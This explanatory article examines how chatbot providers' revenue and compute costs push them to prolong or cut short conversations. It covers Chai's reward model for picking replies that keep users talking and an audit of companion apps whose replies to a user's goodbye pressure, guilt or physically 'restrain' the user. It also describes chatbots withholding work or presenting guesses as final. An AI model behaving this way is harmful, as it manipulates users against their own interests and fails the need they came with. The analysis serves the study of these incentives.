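# Incentives to prolong or cut short conversations with AI chatbots

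## How a chatbot provider gains or loses from one more message

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, in conversations of one exchange or hundreds. Most run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write their replies piece by piece. ChatGPT, the best known, had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Other chatbots help programmers write software, answer customers on a shop's website, or play a friend or partner in a companion app, which is built around a continuing relationship with a character rather than around tasks. The companies that run chatbots earn money from advertising, monthly subscriptions and charges for use, but they pay for computing each time the model replies. A company can do better when people keep talking or when they stop, depending on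 how its income compares with its costs.

A provider that gains from another message has an incentive for *engagement optimization*, which means designing or training a system to increase how long or how often people use it. When another message leaves the provider worse off, the incentive is for *premature disengagement*, in which a system ends, discourages or puts less into a conversation before it has met the user's need. This includes cases where the chatbot keeps responding but withholds the work, for instance by giving a two-line sketch to someone who asked for a finished program.

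Judging whether a conversation is too long or too short requires a standard for when it should end. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) provides a usable one in its model of online media. It uses $W$ for the value a person would get from doing something else, so the next item is worth having only if its value exceeds $W$. Applied to chatbots, this means it is in the user's interest to continue until another message is no longer worth the time it takes. Someone who wants a pasta recipe may reach that point after one reply, and someone looking for a bug in a program may reach it after sixty. Length alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a conversation went on too long or stopped too soon.

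### What a message costs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and providers usually bill by the token. Inference cost is what the provider spends on computing to produce answers, not including the cost of training the model.

It costs less for a model to read a token than to write one. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, a guide to the company's programming tool, explains why. The model reads the whole request in one phase, then writes its answer one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 successive runs of the model. Written tokens keep the processors busy for much longer, and Anthropic charges roughly five times as much for them as for tokens read. They include the model's "thinking", the working-out it does before and while it answers.

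Long chats cost more for a less obvious reason. With every new message the software sends the model the entire conversation so far, and the model reads it again from the top. Suppose each turn (a user's message and the reply) adds 500 tokens. The model reads 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second, 1,500 on the third. After $n$ turns the total is

$$500 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

which comes to 105,000 tokens for 20 turns and 410,000 for 40. Twice the conversation means almost four times the reading.

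Caching greatly reduces the cost of rereading the conversation. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can load its stored work on those tokens instead of repeating it. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for tokens read from the cache and up to double the normal price for tokens written to it. If every new token is charged at the double rate, the reading in the 20-turn chat costs the same as 29,500 tokens at the normal price, instead of 105,000. For 40 turns, it costs the same as 79,000 instead of 410,000. The second half of the 40-turn chat still costs about 1.7 times as much to read as the first half, compared with nearly three times as much without a cache.

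The saving depends on the user coming back soon. On a Claude subscription the cache expires after an hour without a message, and for developers who connect their own software to the model it normally expires after five minutes. In the 40-turn example, a forty-first message within the hour costs the equivalent of 3,000 ordinary tokens to read. The same message after the cache expires can cost 41,000, because the provider has to process and store the whole history again. So a person who returns to one conversation occasionally over several days can cost the provider more than someone who writes as many messages in one sitting.

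When the conversation history is cached, much of the cost of a turn comes from the reply. A 300-token reply costs about as much as 1,500 tokens of fresh input or 15,000 tokens of cached history, and the example conversation doesn't reach 15,000 tokens of history until turn 31. Before then, a provider saves more by shortening replies and reducing thinking than by reducing the number of turns. Premature disengagement can therefore take that form while the conversation continues.

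These figures are Anthropic's prices, not its costs, which the company does not break down by message, and other providers may trim or summarize old turns instead of sending them all. The general direction is still well supported. *Reconsidering Conversational Norms in LLM Chatbots for Sustainable AI* (de Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos, 2025) reviews studies in which energy use rises with the length of both the input and the output. The paper has no measurements of its own and focuses on the environment, but it also notes that chatbots often write more than people need to solve their problem. A shorter answer can therefore save the provider money and suit the user, so evidence that a company cut its costs does not by itself show that anyone was worse off.

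### Four ways of paying

The provider's gain from one more turn is the revenue it adds minus the cost it adds:

$$\text{gain} = \Delta\text{revenue} - \Delta\text{cost}$$

The cost is always above zero, so the sign depends on how the money comes in.

| Arrangement | Revenue from one more turn | Sign of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The chance of a click or sale, times what the advertiser pays for it | Positive if this exceeds the cost; negative where no ad can appear |
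| Flat subscription | Nothing now, perhaps a better chance of renewal | Negative this month; can be positive over a longer period |
| Payment per token | The price of the tokens in that turn | Positive while the price exceeds the cost |
| Payment per resolved request | Nothing extra once the chatbot has answered | Negative after an answer; before it, positive if the turn leads to one |

Advertising revenue depends less directly on holding attention for a chatbot than for a video site. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) described plans to place ads at the bottom of answers on the free tier and on Go, the company's cheapest paid subscription. OpenAI reported that by August most campaigns used bids per click or bids tuned to an outcome such as a purchase. In those campaigns, an extra message earns nothing unless it leads to something the advertiser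 values. OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, and out of accounts that it believes belong to minors. A free user's twenty messages about a new kitchen may bring in enough advertising money to cover the cost of answering them, but twenty about a bereavement would cost just as much to answer and bring in none.

Advertising revenue per person is small as well. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized advertising revenue was 3 billion dollars after a spike on Cyber Monday, and 2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Spread over a billion weekly users, the higher figure comes to about six cents per user per week. The average for users who see ads must be higher, since several tiers have none. Even so, a very talkative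 free user could easily cost more than the ads bring in. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's announcement of its advertising test, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026).

A flat subscription pushes both ways. The fee has already arrived, so an extra message this month is pure cost. But people who get a lot of use from a service are more likely to renew, and a company that looks beyond the month has to count that too:

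$$\text{gain} = \Delta r \times M - c$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the extra turn, $\Delta r$ is how much the turn raises the chance of renewal, and $M$ is the profit the company expects from the subscriber afterwards. If a turn costs one cent and a subscriber is worth 60 dollars in future profit, the company recovers the cost if the turn raises the chance of renewal by at least one in 6,000.

That calculation assumes the subscriber is worth keeping. $M$ shrinks as use grows, and it is negative for someone whose computing costs more than the fee, so a renewal only extends the loss. Caswell (2026), in *'The math doesn't work'*, reports an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the heaviest ChatGPT and Claude subscribers use thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a plan that costs 200 dollars. If that value reflects retail prices, it overstates the loss, because retail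 prices normally include a margin. The companion app Character.AI had a related problem, with heavy use that cost more than it earned. Under a flat fee, the most profitable subscribers are those who keep paying but seldom write. The provider still has reason to encourage more use by light users who might otherwise cancel, and to limit use by heavy users who will renew anyway.

Companies have responded by charging for heavy work by usage. 极客公园's *为什么AI服务订阅制，注定会走向消亡？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists changes made in one spring. OpenAI switched its programming tool Codex from charges per message to charges per token in April, and GitHub moved its Copilot assistant to metered credits on 1 June. Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscription allowance to run third-party agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It also announced that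 its new top model, Claude Fable 5, would leave the subscription plans after two weeks and cost extra. One developer found that a single programming session used nearly $100 worth of tokens on a $100-a-month plan.

极客公园's conclusion that AI subscriptions are bound to die out seems too strong, since its examples come largely from programming and agents, where one request can set off dozens of rounds of reading and writing. For ordinary chat, OpenAI was betting on a low flat fee plus advertising. At the start of 2026, it expected the 8-dollar Go plan to reach 112 million users within the year and the 20-dollar Plus plan, which has no ads, to fall by 80% to 9 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026). Because Go users pay a flat fee and also see ads, the signs in the table can conflict within a single account.

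When customers pay per token and the price exceeds the cost, the provider gains from each extra turn, longer reply and additional stretch of thinking. But customers see the bill and can switch providers. That may be why most of Anthropic's guide explains how to use fewer tokens, by clearing the conversation between tasks, pointing to the exact file and silencing commands that print hundreds of useless lines. Seeing the bill protects customers less when they cannot verify the token count, which leaves room for overbilling.

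Payment per resolved request reverses the incentive, but its effect depends on what counts as "resolved". Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges businesses 99 cents when its chatbot Fin resolves a conversation. In Intercom's help page *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher calls a resolution "confirmed" when the customer writes something like "that helped", and "assumed" when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for anything more. According to Sher, a customer who is frustrated with the answer and leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and Intercom charges for it.

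Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks. Once Fin has given an answer, another question can only add cost and put the fee at risk, whereas Intercom secures the fee if the customer doesn't reply. Intercom collects 99 cents if the customer disappears after an answer, but nothing if the customer disappears after a clarifying question. A provider that trained its chatbot on billable outcomes alone would therefore end up with one that guesses too early and presents its answers as final.

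Intercom has some protections against this. It does not charge when the customer asks for a human, or when Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over, and it reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. These rules do not cover customers who give up or telephone instead. Intercom also still bills a resolution if a customer asks for a human, Fin is set to collect some information first, and the customer then stops replying.

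In a post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer called bosbeest asked why a conversation should count as resolved when a human colleague had stepped in after Fin's answer. The customer argued that nobody would step in unless the problem remained. Intercom's staff replied that the company had wrongly told an audience that a colleague's reply would cancel the charge. Another vendor, SparrowDesk, uses a similar definition and bills a conversation as resolved if 24 hours of silence follow the chatbot's last reply.

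None of this shows that Fin or any other product drives customers away. It shows where the fee would reward doing so.

### When people stay longer than they want to

The conflicts described so far are between the company's interest and the user's. Kleinberg and colleagues found a problem that exists even when the company only wants to make its users happy.

In their example, a guest at a party finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that too and goes home wishing there had been fewer chips. The host meant well but made things worse by treating what the guest did as proof of what the guest wanted. The same inference would probably have been fine with a bowl of salad.

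The model behind the story divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item has an average value $\bar v$ to the considered self and takes up time that would be worth $W$ to the user elsewhere. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability $q$. The impulsive self wants more with probability $p$, and the user then goes on to the next item automatically, whatever the considered self prefers. The paper's term for $p$ is the "moreishness" of the content.

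A session then has two phases. In the first the considered self is still getting something out of it. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each brings a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. In the second phase the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which wastes $W$. Adding the two phases gives the expected benefit $S$ and the expected length $T$:

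$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit falls below zero, the considered self stays away altogether and both numbers drop to zero.

Some figures make the trouble visible. Let $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and raise only the moreishness:

| Moreishness $p$ | Average items per session | Net benefit to the user |
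|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| Higher still | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness rises, sessions grow longer and the user gets less out of them, until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform had instead left moreishness at zero and improved the content so that people actually wanted 14 items rather than 10, the user's benefit would have risen to 7. The average session would then be 14 items long, the same as in the row where the benefit is 1, so the platform could not tell the two cases apart by session length.

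Something moreish can also be good for the user. In another of the paper's examples, moreishness and value rise together, as they might if a chatbot's humour makes it both harder to leave and better company. If $\bar v$ rises by 0.4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the user is best off at $p = 0.5$, with a benefit of 6 instead of 5. Past that point the benefit declines, but sessions keep lengthening until $p$ reaches about 0.9, so a company guided by session length will raise $p$ beyond what is best for the user.

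The model describes feeds, which differ from conversations. A chatbot user has to type something to continue, which gives the considered self a chance to step in that autoplay does not. But a chatbot, unlike a video, can prompt the user to reply by ending its message with a question or an unfinished story. The model also leaves out the cost of serving each item, so it gives the provider no reason to cut people off. It can still be used to calculate the harm of doing so. A user who wanted ten items and got four loses the net value of the other six, which is 3 units in the example. A short session looks the same in the data whether the user left satisfied or gave up.

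OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not judge success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues gives that choice some support. In the model, the considered self decides whether to come back, so a return visit is better evidence of real benefit than a long session is. But people may return even when they benefit little. The user in the third row of the table keeps returning for a benefit of 1 where 5 was possible. The model also leaves out the way past use can build a craving, which would bring people back for reasons other than benefit. Retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, is also a measure of how often people use a product, so training a chatbot to raise it would be engagement optimization by definition, even if nobody's sessions grew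 longer. Monitoring retention, as OpenAI describes doing, is not the same as training on it.

### Where an incentive can enter the chatbot's behaviour

A provider's financial incentive affects users only when it shapes the product, through either a person's decisions or an automatic process. This can happen in six places.

1. The training reward. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. If the scores reflect how long people went on chatting, the chatbot learns whatever habits lengthen chats, without anyone having to write those habits down. A reward that penalizes long answers works in the other direction.
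2. The choice among candidate replies. A system can write several replies to the same message and send only the one that scores best. The companion app Chai used this method to keep users talking. It can change a chatbot's character with no change to the model that does the writing.
3. Hidden instructions. Ahead of the user's first message most products insert a text, the system prompt, that the user normally does not see. One line there can tell the model to close with a question or to keep its answers brief, and the company can rewrite it in an afternoon.
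4. Default settings. Reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much a model thinks before and while it answers, matters most for cost, because thinking consists of the more expensive written tokens. A lower default saves money on every user who never opens the menu.
5. The choice of model. When Go arrived in the United States in January 2026 it ran on GPT-5.2 Instant, a lighter model, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Some products also switch between models during a conversation, and the user may not notice.
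6. Usage limits. Go allowed ten times as many messages as the free tier. Limits can also tighten without any change in the headline number: while Fable 5 was still part of Claude subscriptions, each use of it counted about double against the allowance.

Outsiders can inspect some of these places much more easily than others. Users know when they hit a message limit, but a change in the training reward shows up only as a shift in the chatbot's manner, which can have many causes.

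OpenAI has said that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design consistent with that promise, in which the system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies. This separation makes it hard for an advertiser to get a product into an answer. It does not prevent a training reward or hidden instruction from favouring longer conversations, since neither has to pass through the ad system. The only assurance users have on that point is OpenAI's separate statement that it does not optimize for time spent.

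## Chai: choosing replies that keep users talking

Chai is a companion app in which people talk to characters that they or other users have invented. William Beauchamp, a former trader, founded the company behind it, Chai Research, in 2021. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company picked replies that would keep its users talking. The chatbot in the study is long out of date, but the paper is an early published account of a company optimizing a live product for engagement, and it covers the whole method.

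### From a user's silence to the next reply

The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, a freely available language model with six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Chai had trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Irvine and colleagues kept this model unchanged and added a much smaller one to judge its replies. The method has four steps.

1. Label old replies. Chai had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Under the main rule, a reply counts as engaging ($y = 1$) if the user went on to send at least $K$ more messages, and as not engaging ($y = 0$) otherwise. With $K = 2$, a conversation containing ten chatbot replies yields eight ones followed by two zeros. Nobody has to read anything.
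2. Train a reward model on the labels. Given a reply $r$ and the conversation before it, the reward model estimates the probability that the reply is engaging:
$$R(r) = P(y = 1 \mid r, \text{conversation so far})$$
3. Generate several candidates. For each new message from a user, GPT-J writes four different replies. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
4. Send the candidate with the highest $R$ and discard the others.

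Suppose a user writes that it's getting late. One candidate wishes the user good night, and another begins a secret that the character has never told anyone. If past users mostly answered the second kind of reply and not the first, the second scores higher and the user gets the secret. Nobody at Chai had to decide that characters should discourage people from going to bed. (Researchers at Harvard Business School later found emotionally manipulative replies to goodbyes on Chai and four other companion apps.)

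The labels do not show why a conversation ended, so a satisfied user's departure counts against the last replies as much as a bored user's. At the time, users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day. Chai's limit therefore ended some conversations, and the rule as written marks down the last replies in those too.

### What the tests found

Chai tested the reward models on its users in two kinds of A/B test. The short tests usually lasted twelve hours and compared mean conversation length between random groups of users with and without a reward model. The long tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and recorded how many came back.

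Irvine and colleagues report that the method raised mean conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The retention increase is relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 without the method, about 130 would be active with it. The thirty-day test shows that the two figures come from different systems. It compared three reward models, one of which used a different signal, Chai's button for requesting another version of a reply.

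| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The 70% figure appears only in the paper's abstract. The largest gain in the experiments is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. Irvine and colleagues also published the paper with the letter X in place of some numbers. Even so, the tests were randomized and involved large groups, so choosing replies this way almost certainly lengthened conversations and brought more people back.

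The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations, yet it produced twice the gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real but not certain. One would expect such a difference if some of the extra messages in the first row were worth little to the people who sent them, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, though this is only a correlation.

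Chai's measure of conversation length also leaves out the longest conversations. Of the 531,044 recorded on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1%, or roughly 500 conversations, had more than 5,000. Such extreme lengths keep the average from stabilising, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. The reason is sound, but the cutoff excludes the people for whom dependence would be the most obvious worry. It can also hide success by the company's own standard, since a reply that extends a conversation from 95 messages to 105 removes it from the average.

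### How cost limited the method

Chai pays to generate every candidate reply, including those the user never sees. With four per message, it was already spending about four times as much on generating replies as it needed to, purely to make them more engaging. Irvine and colleagues tested eight and sixteen candidates but stayed at four. Compared with four, eight lengthened conversations by 6.9% and sixteen by 13.6%, but each doubling also doubled the inference cost. Making users wait an extra second for each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and an extra two seconds shortened them by 6.1%, which would cancel most of the gain from eight candidates.

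A rough calculation shows how poor a bargain eight could be. Say that each message earns Chai an amount $a$ in advertising and each candidate costs $c$. With four candidates the company makes $a - 4c$ per message. With eight it makes $a - 8c$ on 6.9% more messages, so the change pays only if

$$1.069\,(a - 8c) > a - 4c$$

which works out as $a > 66c$. A message would have to earn more than sixteen times what its four candidates cost. Any extra retention would lower that bar, and the paper gives neither $a$ nor $c$.

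Cost therefore limited how many candidate replies Chai generated, but the reward model scored four candidates by the same standard it would have applied to sixteen. The number rose as the company added computing power. According to a timeline published by Chai Research, it reserved another 1,000 processors in November 2023 and moved to eight candidates in December. By January 2025 it was generating sixteen, Beauchamp said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. Chai's replies appear all at once rather than word by word because the reward model has to score all sixteen complete replies before one is sent. The simplest version of that reward model, Beauchamp said, predicts whether the user will respond.

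According to the timeline, Chai also began using reinforcement learning in May 2023. This method adjusts a model based on the rewards its outputs earn, and Chai used it to make its main chatbot less likely to produce replies that ended a session. From then on, the tendency was part of the model that writes the replies, so removing the selection step would not have removed it.

### Mixing small models

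Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, looked for a way to hold users' attention with less computing. Their system has three small models, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, and picks one at random to write each reply. The chosen model receives the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so the character stays roughly consistent while its manner varies. By the paper's count of arithmetic operations, the mixture needed about a twentieth of the computing of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model with 175 billion parameters.

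Lu and colleagues judged the result by retention and engagement. They measured engagement at a given moment as the share of users in the group who interacted with the app within a set interval before or after it. This share is a proxy for time spent per user. They describe engagement as their main objective and retention as an industry standard that may not capture what really matters. Given what Kleinberg and colleagues showed about session length, retention seems the better main objective.

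Each of the three small models alone had been less engaging than GPT-3.5, but after twenty days the mixture beat GPT-3.5 on both measures, so mixing evidently helped. However, the small models had extra training on conversation, and the 2023 reward model chose among their candidate replies. The paper describes neither advantage for GPT-3.5, so some of the mixture's lead may come from that earlier optimization.

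The two financial pressures pushed in the same direction here. Smaller models made each message cheaper, so the company could afford to let people send more.

### Did the users enjoy it?

Neither paper measured whether the extra time did users any good. The researchers did not ask users whether they had stayed longer than they meant to, regretted it, or found it hard to stop. The closest measure in the 2023 paper is a star rating, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Users gave four stars, the top mark, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict that top mark had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, margin of error 2.5 points). Such ratings, like the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI later used in training GPT-4o, record what a user thought of one reply rather than of the time they spent chatting.

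Longer chats plausibly reflected enjoyment. People open Chai for entertainment, so they have no task to finish, and a long session is no more a sign of failure than staying up late with a novel. In the tests, users also asked for fewer replacement replies and came back more often over a month, neither of which follows automatically from longer sessions. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, found that some moderation could raise retention on Chai, though heavy-handed moderation seemed to lower it. If that is right, optimizing for retention does not simply favour the most extreme replies.

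Beauchamp told Latent Space that forty minutes of swiping through TikTok leaves people feeling they have wasted their time, but a conversation does not, because they are taking part in it. He said users with depression or eating disorders had told the company that the chatbots helped them. He also thought an app could not fool people for long when a bored user could switch to a competitor the same day.

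The return visits are the best evidence for this view, although people can keep returning for a small benefit. The testimonials are weaker evidence because they come from people who chose to write in. Being able to switch protects users who are bored with Chai, but does much less for those who want to stop and can't. Chai could easily have learned more by asking users whether they were happy with the time they had spent. It already had random groups of thousands of users, some with the reward model and some without, and could have compared their answers.

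In March 2023 the widow of a Belgian man said he had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a Chai character. It is unclear from her account whether the selection of replies played any part. Three years later Australia's online safety regulator reported that Chai had not directed users to support services after detecting self-harm in their messages.

### What Chai has changed since

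Chai now relies less on retention to infer what users like. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the company shows users two replies from different models and asks which is better, and that about 5,000 such comparisons are enough to rank a model. This takes around three hours, compared with thirty days for a retention test. The new method does ask users for their opinion, but they give it on the spot, and a three-hour test cannot detect a habit that takes weeks to form. Beauchamp acknowledged a related weakness. He could make any model seem 20% funnier by training it to swear, which made it hard to tell real improvements from superficial ones.

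The company's stated goals have stayed much the same. Chai says in its timeline that its work on larger models in November 2025 aimed to increase revenue and "screentime", and that both rose by 25% the following month. Beauchamp said a typical session lasted 90 minutes and included about 150 messages. In a June 2025 press release carried by the broadcaster WFMJ, Chai advertised that its users spent 196% more time in its app than ChatGPT's users spent in ChatGPT, and had 30% more sessions. Those figures imply that the average Chai session was about 2.3 times as long.

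Chai has also published a safety framework, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), which covers safety training, moderation and audits. In July 2026, while Apple was reviewing the app, the company announced a new safety system meant to protect its customers' "long-term wellbeing", according to PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026). The announcement includes no measurement of wellbeing and describes Chai as designed to be "the most engaging social AI".

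Meanwhile, the cost of computing has led Chai to cut some users off. In January 2026 it ended free access in more than twenty countries, including India, Pakistan and Egypt, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Beauchamp said advertising paid for free users in the United States, Europe, Canada and Japan but not in the countries that lost free access, where he promised a cheap subscription that would still carry ads. In April, according to PiunikaWeb, the company told people who had complained about message limits that free accounts would stay limited because of the cost of processors. By late May, the site reported, free users said they had to wait one to 24 hours before they could write again unless they bought a subscription with unlimited messages.

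A free user can therefore encounter both distortions in one session, first replies that Chai has selected to keep the conversation going and then a limit that stops it. The more someone wants to continue, the more effective the limit is at selling subscriptions. Some requests to subscribe appear as messages from the bots.

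## Companion apps: what they say when a user says goodbye

Choosing replies that keep users talking, as Chai did, conflicts most plainly with users' wishes when they have just said goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) uses chat records, an audit of six apps and three experiments to study how companion apps respond at that moment. Julian De Freitas teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and the paper also examines how such replies might harm the companies.

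### How often people say goodbye

Most people leave a chatbot without saying goodbye. The researchers searched three collections of conversations for 60 parting expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. They also appeared in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment, in which people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day.

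Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones on some apps. Part of that increase may be due to length alone, because the search covered whole conversations and a word like "bye" is more likely to appear somewhere in a long one.

These rates limit how often users can encounter a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The collections don't include any of the five apps found to send such replies. If people on those apps say goodbye about as often, and the apps respond manipulatively 37% of the time, the average in the audit, roughly 4 to 9 of every 100 conversations would include such a reply. Heavy users would probably see more of them.

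### The audit

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, with 200 conversations on each. The users were simulated, although the abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, with instructions to chat naturally and ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's next reply. They used a new account or a fresh chat each time so that earlier conversations could not affect the result. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose popular characters at random.

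Two of the authors read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and sorted the replies into them, with almost perfect agreement.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving would hurt the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
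| Fear of missing out: a reward for staying | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fit more than one category.

Of the 1,000 replies from apps other than Flourish, 374 (37.4%) contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish sent no manipulative replies.

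Some news reports, including Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap* on the site Futurism, give 43% instead. That figure comes from the paper's abstract and was still there in the October 2025 version, although the results in that version give 37.4%. The abstract applies the 43% to all 1,200 goodbyes, but 374 of 1,200 is only 31%. The published counts do give about 43% if Chai is left out as well as Flourish, or if only the three apps that carried advertising are kept. The paper mentions neither calculation, so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft. More recent accounts are closer to 37.4%. *The Prompt* (2026), an HBS AI Institute announcement of a talk by De Freitas, puts the rate at "over one-third", and Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) gives nearly 40% for the five apps.

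Even 37% depends on a broad definition of manipulation. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?", and the simulated users had given the apps some reason to say it by asking an interested question at every turn and then leaving after four exchanges. People say goodbye more often after long conversations, when the apps might give that reply less often. Pleading and restraint are harder to excuse. Emotional neglect appeared in about 8% of the five apps' replies and restraint in 5%. The audit stopped after one reply, so it can't show whether an app would have accepted a second goodbye.

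Companion apps don't have to respond this way. Flourish never did in 200 conversations, so its true rate under these conditions is very likely below 2%. But Flourish differed from the other apps in several ways that could explain the result. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. It also offered a single companion designed for wellbeing, whereas PolyBuzz advertised more than 20 million characters. The comparison doesn't show that changing their business model alone would stop the other apps from sending such replies.

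### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of these replies in an experiment on 24 May 2025. They registered their analysis plan in advance, as they did for the two later experiments. The final sample was 1,161 adults recruited through an online research service. Each talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie gave a scripted reply, either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative tactics, chosen at random for each participant. The experiment left out the rare tactic of ignoring the goodbye. After the reply, participants could end the conversation with a button or continue for up to ten minutes.

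| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Words written | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell (control) | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

Every tactic increased all three measures. The widely quoted 14-fold rise is the increase in messages after the fear-of-missing-out line, from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is large because the starting number was very small, and the increase amounts to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. The other tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds on average. People varied a great deal, so a minority who stayed several minutes probably account for much of the increase.

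The experiment may overstate the tactics' effect because of its control reply. Jessie wished the control group a calm and peaceful day, which left them nothing to answer. In the fear-of-missing-out group, Jessie said there was one more thing but didn't reveal it, so participants had to write back to learn what it was. A harmless question, such as whether the user would be back tomorrow, might also have drawn a reply. No control group received such a question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

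In June the researchers repeated the test with 1,160 people chosen to reflect the US population. They compared only the friendly farewell and the fear-of-missing-out line, after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The line again kept people in the chat, and the length of the conversation made no measurable difference, so the effect doesn't seem to require a bond with the chatbot.

### Why they stayed

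Participants in the first experiment also rated how curious, angry or guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable it had seemed to continue the conversation. The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether these reactions explained the extra activity. This method estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third.

Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This would be expected if annoyed people sent a short retort and left. Curiosity helped explain the increase in all three measures after the fear-of-missing-out line. After "I exist solely for you", curiosity worked in the opposite direction, and the researchers suggest that the neediness may have put people off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

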